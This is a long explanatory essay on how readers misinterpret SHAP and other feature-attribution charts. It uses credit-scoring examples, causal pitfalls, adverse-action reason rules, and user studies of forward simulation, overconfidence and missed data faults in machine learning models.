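The main practical limit of this result is that it describes the worst case. It does not show that SHAP charts of real credit models point the wrong way half the time, and most lenders' models probably do respond to late payments as everyone expects. But a model doesn't have to be perverse for its chart to fail as advice. The accounts card is about as simple as a model can be, and an applicant still can't tell from its contributions which way to move. A reader with only the chart can't tell which kind of model produced it.

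### Models and tests that give an answer

One way to make contributions usable as advice is to restrict the model to a linear one, where a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the loan model were linear and earlier applicants had averaged 0.4 late payments. The applicant has three, which is 2.6 above the average, so her contribution of −0.13 works out to −0.05 per late payment. With two fewer, she would score 0.52 and get the loan. The sign of a contribution would still not be enough to show which way a feature should change. If the contribution is negative, a below-average value should go up and an above-average value should go down.

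A lender can also force its model to be monotonic, so that an extra late payment can never raise a score. The constraint, rather than the chart, then establishes which way an improvement can move the score, and the chart still doesn't show how far. Additivity alone is not enough, since the accounts card is additive and still produced the problem.

Another option is to ask only about tiny changes. Where the model has a gradient, it gives the exact rate at which the score changes with each feature. But that rate may not hold for changes large enough to be useful. In the previous section's loan-amount example, the score rises with the amount around £6,000 but is much lower at £10,000.

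The most general solution is to run the model with the proposed change. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods. To find out whether the applicant with five accounts should close one, the lender enters four and compares the scores. Testing ten values for each of the loan model's six features would take 60 runs, enough to draw six ICE curves. An exact SHAP calculation with 1,000 background records can take about 64,000 runs, because it averages over the background for each of 64 groups of features.

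Direct testing has drawbacks too. Six features with ten values each have a million combinations, so someone still has to choose which joint changes to test. The lender must also be willing to run the tests.

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) cites earlier experimental comparisons in which changing the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest did not always change the decision. This is a weaker failure than a wrong sign, since the score may have moved in the right direction without crossing the threshold, but a refused applicant would still be refused.

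### What data scientists expect importance to mean

Data scientists, like lay readers, can confuse a contribution with the effect of a change. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology studied what data scientists expect from feature importance. They distinguish gradient-based importance, which measures sensitivity to a tiny change in a feature, from ablation-based importance, which measures how the prediction changes when other values replace the feature's own. SHAP is ablation-based. For a 25-year-old, an ablation score measures how much it matters to the prediction that she is 25 rather than some other age, not what would happen if she were a little older.

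Many of the data scientists had expectations that didn't match what the techniques do, according to *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university's news magazine, Cursor. Some expected a single score to have both meanings, which Collaris called "totally incompatible". Weerts partly blamed popular software packages, which make the methods easy to run without understanding them. The article gives no count, so it is evidence that specialists make this mistake, but not of how often they do.

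Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, later expressed the distinction as properties that a reader might expect of an attribution method. They call a method actionable if a small change to an important feature will change the model's score. They consider LIME scores actionable because these approximate a rate of change, but say SHAP values are not always actionable. Even for LIME, this depends on the width of the neighbourhood and whether the software sorts numbers into ranges.

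Collaris and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 546 participants in total. They trained a gradient boosting model on house prices in Boston, using 12 features, and showed people its SHAP values for individual houses. In the main design, each participant saw two of three kinds of chart, one for each of two houses:

- an ordinary bar chart
- a waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended, so that the bars lead from the average price to the predicted one
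- a force plot, in which positive and negative contributions push the prediction from opposite sides

Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the size of the contributions, their sign and how they add up. They did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, and seemed to do worse with force plots. Their skills and experience made no difference to this comparison. The researchers had expected the more elaborate charts to help, especially with questions about how contributions add up, which waterfall plots are designed to show.

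These questions test whether people can read the chart. None of the three topics covers what would happen to the price if a feature changed. A participant could answer every question correctly and still conclude that adding a room would raise the price by the amount the bar shows. Redrawing the chart is unlikely to prevent that mistake, because all three designs display the same numbers.

### From the model to the world

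Suppose the bank does run the model again and finds that lower credit use gives a higher score. This is a fact about the model, of the kind that a counterfactual explanation reports. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that such statements describe the system's conclusions, which need not reflect reality. People can therefore produce them without knowing what causes what.

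SHAP's own documentation includes an article that warns about reading contributions as causes, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, wrote it with Dillon, LaRiviere and other colleagues at Microsoft. They simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They trained a gradient boosting model on eight features but withheld how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had run into, which a real company might never record.

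They then plotted the SHAP values of many customers against the values of each feature. A plot like this shows the direction in which the model's prediction tends to move, which a single contribution does not. For three of these four features, it was a poor guide to the world:

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports go with more renewals | None, and running into bugs reduces renewals |
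| Discount | Larger discounts go with fewer renewals | A small increase |
| Advertising spend | More spending goes with more renewals | None |
| State of the economy | A better economy goes with more renewals | An increase, which the model captured well |

The model correctly associated bug reports with renewal, because customers who need the product use it heavily, report its bugs and renew. It also correctly associated large discounts with lost customers, because sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers they expect to lose, even though the discount itself makes renewal more likely. Need for the product is a confounder in both cases, meaning a common cause of the feature and the outcome. A finance department could use this model to forecast revenue, but an engineering department that used it to decide how to increase renewals would wrongly conclude that it should add bugs.

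Advertising's contribution is misleading for a different reason. The company in the simulation advertises most to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups tend to renew anyway. The data included usage and upgrades, but the training algorithm favours simple models, so the model relied on advertising spend, which summarised both in one number. Dillon and colleagues consider this error more dangerous than the one about bugs because nothing about it looks odd. Many companies would believe that advertising increases renewals and would learn otherwise only after spending the money.

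When the data contain the confounders, analysts can adjust for them. Dillon and colleagues used a method called double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Predict advertising spend from the confounders.
2. Predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of advertising that step 1 failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that step 2 failed to predict.

They correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This adjustment can't remove the influence of need on the discount result, because need is not in the data. The company could instead give discounts at random and compare renewals. The result for the economy needed no correction because the economy was unrelated to the other features and to any unmeasured factors.

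A feature can affect the score without being related to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on regular income, but the bank records only total income and this year's one-off bonus. A good linear model would add points for each pound of total income and subtract the same number for each pound of bonus. An applicant with a large bonus then gets a negative contribution for it, although bonuses have nothing to do with repayment. Without the bonus, her total income would have been lower by the same amount, and her score would have been the same.

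### Causal versions of Shapley values

The literature on SHAP uses the word "causal" in two senses. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for the marginal method concerns only the program and the values entered into it. A clerk who types 1 instead of 3 in the box for late payments makes a causal change in this sense, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

Shapley values are much less closely related to causes in the world. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, analysed this relation using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on each other. They concluded that a variable's Shapley value doesn't reflect its causal relationship with the outcome. It doesn't even reliably show which variables a model can do without, since removing one with a high value may not make the predictions worse.

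Other researchers have tried to build real-world causes into the formula. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes how the absent features get their values. When a feature joins the group, the method treats it as if someone had set its value in the real world, which affects the features it influences but not those that influence it. An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, instead restricts the order in which features join, so that causes always come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry property.

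Both need information about causes that is not in the model. The example from the previous section, in which the model outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, shows how much depends on it. For the case where both equal 1, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as follows:

| Assumed relation between the features | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric values, conditional method |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
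| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The rows use the same model and data and differ only in the causal assumption, which can move all the credit from one feature to the other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treats this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation of the asymmetric version. Supporters can reply that stating causal assumptions is more honest than making them unconsciously. That seems right, but stating assumptions helps only people who have good grounds for them.

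Some later methods estimate the causal relations from the data. Bucur (2025), who helped develop causal Shapley values, lists one that first uses an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to find a complete causal diagram, and another that reweights Shapley values by estimated causal strengths. DirectLiNGAM assumes that relations between the variables are linear and that there are no hidden common causes. The unrecorded need for the product in the subscription example would violate the second assumption.

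Causal versions also do not solve two of the earlier problems. First, they explain the model's prediction, so they can include the effect of a longer time in a job on income, and through income on the score, but not the effect on whether the applicant repays. Second, they still average over orders and background cases. For the accounts card, where accounts is the only feature, every version gives −8 to both the applicant with one account and the applicant with five.

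### Contributions as reasons for refusal

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. A ranked list of contributions looks like a convenient source of these reasons. The official commentary suggests that the lender look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes these rules and adds that it is unclear whether firms actually use either method.

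For a scorecard that adds up points, both methods are SHAP calculations with different backgrounds. The applicant's SHAP value for a feature equals her points for it minus the comparison group's average. The choice of comparison group can therefore change the reasons in the letter. The refused applicant's income could become one of them if the lender compared her only with people who passed.

The commentary doesn't require the lender to give a direction, so a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. For the accounts card, the lender could therefore send the same accurate letter, with the reason "number of accounts", to an applicant who should open an account and to one who should close an account.

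Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the letter. Barocas and colleagues distinguish justification, telling people what counted against them, from guidance on how to get a different result. Attributions suit justification much better. An applicant may need to know that a feature she can't change weighed heavily, because she might want to contest the decision. A counterfactual explanation that lists only easy changes could hide this. But the lawmakers behind the Act also wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit was deficient, and applicants will probably read the reasons as guidance whatever the lender intends.

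Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that must hold for reasons or counterfactuals to work as guidance. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Their example involves income and length of employment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to twice her years in her job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns 44,000 and has been in her job for five years scores 54, so an explanation might advise her to earn 6,000 more. If she takes a new job that pays 50,000, her years in the job reset to zero and her score falls to 50. If she stays for two more years and her pay rises by only 2,000, she reaches 60. The advice treats her years in the job as fixed, but both options change them.

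Another assumption is that the training data provide a fair common scale. To decide which feature is furthest from a target, a method has to compare different units, such as dollars of income and years of employment. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate $5,000 of income with a year of employment and a competitor whose data equate $10,000 with a year. The two lenders could give the same person different reasons, and neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her, since a pay rise may be easy for one applicant to get and impossible for another.

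Lenders also have to assume that the features matter only for the loan. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay because a lender told him to lengthen his employment. Leaving features out of a letter creates a related problem. The refused applicant's letter would list late payments, credit use and the age of her oldest account, but not her nine years in her job, because those helped her. She might then change jobs to earn more, without knowing that she was giving up something the model had counted in her favour.

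The remaining assumption is that the model is stable and monotonic and gives a simple yes or no. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long passes the favoured range. Real lenders also set interest rates, and the steps that qualify someone for a high-interest loan may not qualify her for a low-interest one.

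A lender could avoid several of these problems by letting applicants try out changes and see the resulting scores. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist this, because enough trials would reveal the model. Trials also can't protect applicants from later changes to the model. Lenders retrain credit models regularly, so an applicant who spends a year following accurate advice may apply to a model that no longer rewards it. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes must be granted the loan even if the lender's model has changed.

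## Reading one explanation as knowledge of the model

After studying the refused applicant's chart, the loan officer may feel that he knows how the bank's model works, with late payments and heavy credit use lowering a score and a good income and a steady job raising it. If he is right, he should be able to roughly predict the next applicant's score from her record.

In a forward simulation task, researchers show people new cases, ask them what the model will output, and count the answers that match its actual output. These answers count even when the model is wrong. For example, a loan officer who predicts that the model will refuse a reliable borrower is scored as correct if it does.

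The accuracy figure needs to be compared with a baseline. If the bank refuses 70% of applicants, an officer who always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the model.

It also matters whether people see an explanation of the new case. An officer who has the next applicant's SHAP chart can add its bars to the average of 0.60 to get her score. The researchers have to hide that chart to test whether he learned something from earlier charts that applies to her.

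Many studies instead ask people to rate how well they understand the model. These ratings are much easier to collect, but they measure a feeling of understanding, which people can have even when they can't predict the model's outputs.

### Why a chart may not apply to the next case

Consider an invented lending model with two features. It gives applicants a score of 0.30 if they have at least two late payments and use more than 80% of their credit limit, and 0.70 otherwise. Half of earlier applicants had at least two late payments, half used more than 80% of their limit, and the two features are independent, so the average score is 0.60. The bank approves applicants who score 0.50 or more.

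| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 82% | 79% |
| SHAP value of late payments | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| SHAP value of credit use | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The applicants are almost identical, but the bank refuses A and approves B. Someone who had seen only A's chart would probably expect the bank to refuse B too, since the chart doesn't show the cut-off at 80%. Both applicants have three late payments, but the scores for late payments also differ, because late payments matter in this model only when credit use is high.

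If the model were linear, one chart would usually be enough to predict every later score, because a reader who knew the feature averages could work out the coefficients. But a chart doesn't show whether the model is linear. An ICE curve also describes only one case, though some readers have applied one applicant's curves to others.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how complex things work until someone asks them to explain the details, and then they rate their understanding lower. Later studies found the same for bicycles, voting and other subjects.

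Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who read SHAP values. They ran one study with 40 people, each moderated over video, and an unmoderated online study with 107. Participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's prediction of default risk for each. Red or blue shading showed how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could also load more requests or invent one and see its prediction, so they could learn from much more than a single chart.

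They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions.

| Stage just completed | Mean rating, moderated | Mean rating, online |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saw predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
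| Wrote an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly in the moderated study and 2.66 online; guessing would give 1.86. Writing an account of the model made many of the moderated participants less confident. The online participants, who had spent less than half as long exploring the SHAP values, mostly kept their confidence ratings the same until they saw their results. Answering the questions didn't lower average confidence in either group, so people apparently didn't notice how badly they were doing.

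As six participants thought aloud, Chromik and colleagues saw them turn single cases into general rules. All six realised that features interact, but they often misjudged how much. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender, in those cases.

The results show that a high self-rating is poor evidence that someone can predict the model. They don't show that SHAP caused most of the overconfidence, since the online group already rated themselves 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and seeing the SHAP values raised that by only 0.42. Everyone had seen SHAP values before taking the test, so we don't know whether the values improved people's predictions, made them worse or had no effect.

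In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues later found the opposite mistake, in which people read a global explanation as if it described individual cases. They showed 200 members of the public four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance. 68% answered correctly when asked about something the chart did show, such as which feature mattered most.

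Another question was whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The importance chart doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, so the right answer was "cannot infer". The highest accuracy on questions of this type with any of the four explanations was 39%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Participants using the importance chart did significantly worse than the highest score. People who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

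### Saliency maps and new images

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested forward simulation on images. The researchers used a neural network that labelled the objects in photographs, and deliberately kept its accuracy below the best available so that it would make mistakes. For each of 14 new photographs, 64 participants predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse. As a guide, they were given 12 similar photographs with the network's results, half successes and half failures. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, which highlight the pixels that counted for or against a label.

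In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of a network's outcomes correctly, against 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer in 14, and random guessing would get 50%. The maps did help people name image features that the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that researchers should look beyond explanations of single cases.

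Later image studies have not given a clearer answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Colin and colleagues, who trained people with saliency maps from different methods and then asked them to predict the model's output on new images. Maps that scored higher on measures of correctness didn't clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods' maps also look different, and because people can recognise what is in a picture without a map.

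### Does a more correct explanation help?

One possible reason for such weak results is that the explanations were wrong. Baer and colleagues tested this in March 2026 by controlling how correct the explanations were. They gave 200 people a task in which neither general knowledge nor visual skill would help. Each case was a wiggly line of 200 points that a supposed AI had put in class A or class B. The line contained a short peak for class A or a short valley for class B, but random movement produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap marked the stretch of the line that had determined the class.

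The researchers wrote the classification rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap should mark. For one group, the heatmap covered the right stretch completely. For the others, they shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the correct class after each, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. They saw a heatmap with all 40 lines.

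| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and reducing overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly 15 percentage points. Developers of explanation methods often compete over small gains in measured correctness, and this experiment doesn't settle whether gains of that size help anyone.

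Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others stayed near chance. A correct heatmap shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what matters there. An attribution chart likewise shows which features counted in one case and leaves the reader to infer the rule. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name the rule afterwards. The other 11 may have learned it without being able to put it into words, or found another way to use the heatmap.

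Self-ratings were again a poor guide to understanding. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group, who saw perfect heatmaps. Ratings correlated somewhat with participants' prediction accuracy in the 100% group and hardly at all in the others. Someone reading a real attribution can't check how correct it is, so they can't tell which of these groups they resemble.

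The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the shifted ones were just useless or drew attention away from the right place. The task was also abstract, so the results may not apply to people like loan officers, whose knowledge of lending could help them spot a bad explanation or make them too ready to believe a familiar one.

### How people use the charts

The scores in these studies don't show how people arrived at their answers. *CoAX* (April 2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted a model's output from five features. In one task, the model sorted wines into two types based on their chemical properties.

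Their method depended on what they saw:

- With no explanation, they picked a few features that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest.
- With an attribution chart, they all added up the bars for each type, often looking only at the longest ones.
- With an importance chart, which leaves out the scores against the prediction, they used several methods. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values on the features with the longest bars. Others guessed which type each bar favoured and then added them up. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the wine's actual values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.

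Adding up the bars works well but requires no knowledge of the model. The researchers then ran a larger online experiment with 335 people, who had all passed a test on reading the display. Each person practised on ten cases per session with feedback. Those who practised with charts then made predictions both with and without a chart of the new case.

| Correct predictions | Forest type | Income | Wine |
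|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribution chart of the new case visible | 94.7% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Same people, chart hidden | 56.6% | 79.7% | 66.7% |
| People who never saw explanations | 58.0% | 68.4% | 61.3% |

On the forest data, people did almost perfectly when they had the chart. Without it, they did no better than people who had never seen one. They had learned to read the chart but almost nothing about the model. The income figures look more encouraging, perhaps because people already have some idea of how age and education relate to pay.

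*CoAX* reports a general trend that practice with explanations significantly improved predictions made without them. But in separate tests for each of the three datasets and two kinds of chart, only one of the six comparisons with the untrained group was significant, the one for importance charts on the wine data.

### A model of the reader

The researchers also turned the students' methods into a cognitive model, a program that imitates how a person decides. It stores earlier cases and gives each one a weight

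$$S=e^{-\alpha d+A},\qquad A=-\lambda\ln(\Delta t)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the old case and the new one, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the old case. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, a case from four times as long ago gets half the weight, and the program drops cases that have faded too far. The probability of answering "type 1" is the type 1 cases' share of the total weight. If they have a weight of 3 and the type 2 cases have a weight of 1, the probability is 75%.

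Each method changes part of this calculation. To model someone who attends to a few features, the program computes the distance over only those features. To model someone who adds up the bars, it converts the signed total directly into a probability. It can also answer at random, which best described 14.2% of participants. When the attribution chart was hidden, between 32% and 65% of people, depending on the dataset, still seemed to estimate the bars from memory and add them up. The rest went back to attending to a few features.

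The program closely reproduced each group's average accuracy on the income data, with a correlation of 0.988. The researchers also compared its predictions of individual answers with those of three standard machine learning models. For people who had attribution charts, the program assigned a typical probability of about 73% to the answers they actually gave, compared with 65% for the best of the three models. However, the program has more adjustable settings than those models. On a measure that penalises extra settings, it did slightly better than all three for people with no explanation or an importance chart, but worse than two of them for people with attribution charts.

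The researchers chose each person's method and settings to fit the same answers they used for this comparison. The figures therefore measure how well the program can describe people's answers after the fact, and a test on new answers from the same people would be harder. The program is probably most useful, as the researchers propose, for suggesting hypotheses before a study with real participants.

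### Agreement with the reader's own view

Some evaluations don't ask people to predict anything. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, 37 people judged FeatureSHAP. This method splits a prompt or piece of code into meaningful segments and gives each a Shapley-based score for its influence on a language model's output. The paper calls the participants practitioners, but most were doctoral or master's students from the researchers' own academic network, and 18.9% worked in industry.

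Each participant saw six examples with the influential segments highlighted and rated from 1 to 5 whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the model's output. The median rating was 4, which the paper presents as evidence of faithfulness.

The participants could see the prompt and the output but not what the model had relied on, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. If the model had chosen its approach because of one odd variable name, a faithful explanation would highlight that name and probably get a low rating. The paper acknowledges that the ratings reflect participants' perceptions rather than known facts about the model's behaviour.

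High agreement can also make people think they have learned something about the model when the highlighting has only matched their own assumptions. Some participants saw a practical risk in this. One wrote that they "might mistakenly accept generated code" that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on opinion. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, and kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave the extra sentence an average score of between 0.01 and 0.05, while random scoring gave it 0.16 or more. This is some evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers knew the sentence hadn't changed the output.

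A harder version of the test added a sentence from another prompt in the same collection. This version also compared FeatureSHAP with a second language model, which read the prompt and output but never ran the model being explained, so it could score segments only on how relevant they looked. Its average scores for the extra sentence were 0.014 to 0.031, close to FeatureSHAP's 0.009 to 0.035, although FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons. Out-of-place text is easy to spot, so a scorer that relies on plausibility can nearly pass this test. To tell the two methods apart, researchers would need a model that they know relies on something that looks irrelevant.

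## Reading an explanation as proof that the model is sound

Before the bank starts using its loan model, one of its data scientists looks through the SHAP charts of a few dozen applicants. Late payments and credit use have the longest bars, income usually helps, and nothing looks odd. She concludes that the model is sound, meaning that it learned from correct data and will predict well for new applicants.

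Her charts can't support that conclusion, because the Shapley formula uses only the model's outputs and the background records, not whether anyone repaid a loan. If a recession began and half of the approved borrowers stopped paying, the model would be much less accurate, but every bar would be the same length if the bank recalculated the charts. The formula also doesn't correct errors in the records, so if a clerk entered incomes wrongly, a faithful chart shows how the model uses the wrong incomes.

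Attribution charts can still expose faults. For example, a long bar for the day of the week is a good reason to look for an error in the data. A chart without strange bars is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how often faulty models produce ordinary-looking charts and how often people miss strange bars.

### Six planted problems

Much of the research on what people miss starts from *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Microsoft. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a task. The task used American census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

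Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received a notebook with the data, a trained model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and can be read directly from plots of those curves. The researchers asked a question about each problem and counted the problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

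| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---:|
| Missing values | Entered the average age, 38, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work well on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers among three names for the same kind of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
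| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into ranges such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

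The average overstates how much the charts helped participants find problems. They could find the two problems they noticed most often without looking at a chart, since anyone might doubt that a model from 1994 still works or that 20 cases are enough. The other four were faults in the data that affected the charts, and participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

### The people aged 38

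Filling gaps with an average is a common way to handle missing data, but it distorted the data here because the researchers changed only the records of high earners. Suppose a dataset has 250 people aged 38, 80 of whom (32%) earn over $50,000. If a faulty cleaning step gives the age 38 to another 230 high earners, the group grows to 480, of whom 310 (65%) are high earners. A model trained on these records learns that being 38 is a strong sign of a high income, and its explanation shows a spike at that age.

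The spike is faithful to the model but implausible, since nothing about income changes so sharply at 38 and then changes back. One GAM user who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

One SHAP user ran a separate check by comparing averages in the data, and was satisfied when the result agreed with SHAP ("All's good!"). But the check and the model both used the altered records, so they were bound to agree. Counting the people of each age would have been a better check because it would have shown far too many aged 38.

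### Misuse and disuse

Kaur and colleagues describe these reactions using two terms from research on automation: misuse, which is relying on a tool too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. Most of the 11 participants misused the explanations by accepting them as given instead of using them as leads for further checks. Some trusted the tools partly because many other people used them. One admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason.

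Two participants instead distrusted the explanations. One GAM user complained that the tool offered a visualisation without any interpretation. A SHAP user could not work out how the tool calculated its scores, began to doubt earlier answers and eventually stopped relying on it. This participant had also noticed that different charts used different scales. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed. Disuse can therefore start from a correct observation, but someone who stops using the charts will also miss the spike at 38.

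### Charts with the wrong names

Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, so Kaur and colleagues followed the observations with an online survey that used the same data, models and tools. After discarding meaningless responses, they had answers from 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw GAM charts and the rest saw SHAP charts. In each group, some people saw normal charts and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

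This tests whether people respond to what a chart shows or only to the presence of a chart. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Rearranged names, compared with normal | SHAP, compared with the GAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions about the charts | No difference | Fewer |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference | Lower |
| Mental effort | No difference | Higher |
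| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Higher, but only with rearranged names |
| Suspicions mentioned in writing | No difference | No difference |
| Rating of the model's readiness for use | No difference | No difference |

The first row is unsurprising, because people can correctly identify the third most important feature even in a chart that makes no sense. The last three rows matter more. People who saw the nonsensical charts had less confidence in the model, so they had noticed something, but they were no more likely to write down a suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all four groups, 18.3% of participants rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds thought it was ready.

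Some participants made up stories to fit what they saw. One person who was shown rearranged SHAP charts listed a prediction's supposed reasons, including a college education, a full-time job and a civilian spouse, and wrote that it "makes actual sense". People can make up a story like this for almost any list of features, so finding one easily is weak evidence that the model is sound.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on the charts for single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers in the data. Someone who mistakes them for the true answers will see a chart as direct evidence that the model is accurate, which may partly explain why participants were willing to use the model.

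### Accurate details that reassure

A display can also mislead people about a model without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate, so the model's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it sounds.

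The researchers split 83 members of the public into three groups and showed them the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. Another also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar people. All the added details were correct, but none helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

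People who saw everything trusted the model more than those who saw the least (25.3 against 16.8 on a trust scale). They also rated it as fairer across races (4.8 against 3.9 out of 7). The differences in perceived gender bias, overall bias and ethics were not significant. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people reported a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in the study worked out the whole rule.

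Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores because they would have revealed that the model used only race and gender. The study is therefore not evidence against attributions. It does show that more explanatory material can raise people's opinion of a bad model, at least among people with no training in the field. A bank could unintentionally have the same effect on its auditors by showing them a long report on a model.

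### The case for models that people can read directly

The survey gives some support to those who would rather avoid post-hoc explanation. Kaur and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues against it for high-stakes decisions because the explanation may not faithfully represent the model. A GAM avoids this problem because its plotted curves are the model. In the survey, GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. The GAM was also at least as accurate, getting 90.7% of its test predictions right against 90.4% for the model behind the SHAP charts.

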